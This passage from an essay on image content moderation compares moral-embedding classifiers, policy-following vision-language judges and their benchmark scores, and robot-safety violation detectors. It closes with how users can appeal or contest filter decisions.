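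The labels are less reliable than the results suggest. People had rated about 2,400 of the 15,000 training images, which came from the Socio-Moral Image Database. A classifier trained on that database labelled the rest. When Condez and colleagues asked people to check 200 images, their agreement with one another ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The classifier's agreement with the majority on authority was 0.02, so its authority labels may be little better than guesses. Viewers might also disagree about what an image shows, with some seeing a breastfeeding photograph as care and others as a violation of purity. MoralCLIP can record both concerns, but the database averages everyone's ratings, which Condez and colleagues admit erases cultural differences.

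A similar experiment with text had reached a similar result. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) built a "pluralist" space, which represents several moral concerns instead of a single scale from wrong to right. They used about 35,000 tweets labelled with the virtues and vices of the same five concerns, and trained a sentence encoder to bring tweets with the same labels together. To test it, they sorted words from a moral dictionary into ten clusters. The share of words that matched the most common label in their cluster was 56 per cent for the original encoder, 45 per cent after training on the tweets without their labels, and 71 per cent after training with labels.

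Topics still influenced the distances. Tweets about care and purity lay close together partly because both often contained the word "god", in many cases in messages about hurricane relief. Park and colleagues also warn that using the majority's label for each tweet suppresses minority views, and suggest training on every annotator's answer instead. Both teams made moral judgments that people could inspect and change, which alt-text doesn't allow, but they reduced each disagreement to one answer.

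### Judges that read the policy

A site that uses a vision-language model as the judge can change its rules by editing a written policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same 62 pairs of pictures under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59 per cent under the strictest, which forbade even a couple's embrace.

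Replacing the checker with a vision-language model doesn't guarantee an improvement. On UnsafeBench's sexual content, Stable Diffusion's old checker scored an F1 of 0.785, the general model Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.355, and the version that Piao and colleagues trained for safety scored 0.89. UnsafeBench has a fixed policy, though, so these scores don't measure whether a model can follow a change in the rules.

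*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this. It paired 265 images with different combinations of 28 policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. For instance, one nudity policy allows exposed bodies in medical or educational pictures, while a family policy forbids them everywhere. The flip score measures how often a model judged an image correctly under both a policy that allowed it and one that forbade it. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

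| Judge | Accuracy | Flip score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 52.6% | 4.8% | 0.27 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | not given | not given |

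The models at the top of the table did far worse than a coin toss on the flip score, apparently because they judged mostly by the picture, even when given the policy, and so usually reached the same verdict under both policies. Models newer than those tested in July may do better.

PolicyShiftGuard was trained on matched examples with the same image but different policies. If s₁ is the model's "unsafe" score under a policy that forbids the image and s₂ is its score under one that allows it, part of the loss is max(0, *m* − (s₁ − s₂)). This term is zero only when s₁ exceeds s₂ by at least the margin *m*. Without it, the model's average F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2 out of 100. But on policies it hadn't been trained on, PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy was 69.9 per cent, below Gemini's 78.3 per cent, although its flip score was still higher.

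The labels are unusually easy to check. Three models listed facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A fixed rule for each policy then turned those facts into a verdict, so a critic can dispute the facts or the rule. But when PolicyShiftGuard judges a new image, it returns "false", or "true" with the category of the violation, without applying these rules step by step.

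*SafeVision* (2025) describes a judge that can give a label alone or a label with an explanation. An explanation is useful to a user only if it reflects what produced the verdict. When Song and colleagues let a larger Qwen model reason before answering, its flip score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 per cent, but the time per image rose from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. Training PolicyShiftGuard to reason made it less accurate.

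Even the fast version takes much more computing time than CLIP. A million uploads at 0.16 seconds each would take about 44 hours on one processor, compared with a little over an hour at the 4.5 milliseconds that Han and colleagues measured for a CLIP query, though the hardware may differ. A site could save money by running the judge only on pictures that CLIP flags, as long as CLIP never blocks a picture by itself. The judge could then clear pictures that CLIP flagged wrongly, but it would not catch the ones that CLIP missed.

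### Judges that find nothing wrong

A robotics study shows how badly such judges can fail. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai asked eleven vision-language models whether a robot arm had broken a written rule to avoid certain objects. Half of the 500 camera views showed a violation, such as an object the robot had touched or knocked over.

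Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos v3 Super detected none of the 250 violations, and two other models detected fewer than 2 per cent. These four answered "no failure" almost every time, which still gave them an accuracy of about 50 per cent. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy. It detected 56.4 per cent of violations and correctly cleared 95.2 per cent of the harmless views. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6 per cent of violations but raised a false alarm on nearly two thirds of the harmless views.

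These percentages don't apply to uploaded photographs. A single view of a table may not show that a carton has moved, and a nude body is easier to see. But a judge that almost always answers "safe" could still appear very accurate on a photo site. If 3 per cent of uploads break the rules, answering "safe" every time would be right 97 per cent of the time without stopping anything. A site should therefore ask for separate rates of false blocks and false passes, measured on pictures like its own.

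A site can also send doubtful cases to people. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that every model it tested was much cheaper than human reviewers at checking videos for advertisers, so a site would want to use people sparingly. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) chooses which cases to send by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake, which the site has to set. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake and reviewers are always right, the site should send any case in which the model has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

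### Who can dispute the result

How the mother could argue with the site would depend on the repair it chose. With an encoder like Safe-CLIP, she would have to find out which of 165,000 generated examples affected pictures like hers. With projection, she could object to the chosen direction, but it has no obvious connection to breastfeeding. With MoralCLIP, she could argue that the raters don't represent her community. With a written policy, she could point to the clause that allows breastfeeding. The policy is therefore the easiest of these to contest, although the model that applies it is as hard to inspect as CLIP.

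Sites that keep a similarity gate could at least publish its concepts and thresholds. Hiding the concepts in Stable Diffusion's checker gave limited protection, because outsiders soon worked out what the list covered. It also left users to guess why the checker had blocked their pictures. A published list would have shown immediately that the checker had no concept for violence. But a list wouldn't show which pictures lie close to each concept, so sites should also publish examples from both sides of each threshold.

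People affected by the filter can help to choose those examples. Breastfeeding mothers and breast cancer patients know which pictures they need to share, and they can test a filter without access to its code. A test of 10 pictures proves very little, even if the filter allows them all. If it allows all 300 pictures in a random sample, the site can be about 95 per cent confident that the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 100 such pictures. The site also has to commit to changing something if the filter fails, because otherwise the volunteers are doing unpaid work that doesn't help them.

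Local thresholds let a breastfeeding support group and a primary school weigh the two kinds of error differently while using the same encoder. They can't correct how the encoder ranks pictures, so they don't help if it places a breastfeeding photograph closer to "nudity" than a pornographic one. Letting each group set its own threshold also works poorly when the person at risk is outside the group, as when members share someone's intimate pictures without consent.

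An appeal worked for the Brazilian user whose breast cancer post Instagram removed because the user knew about the removal, a written exception applied, and the Oversight Board had the power to overturn the decision. A site could also use successful appeals to find recurring errors, though most appeals would come from people with the time and confidence to complain. Appeals don't help someone whose picture a CLIP filter dropped from a training dataset, because that person gets no notice and the new model trains without the picture.
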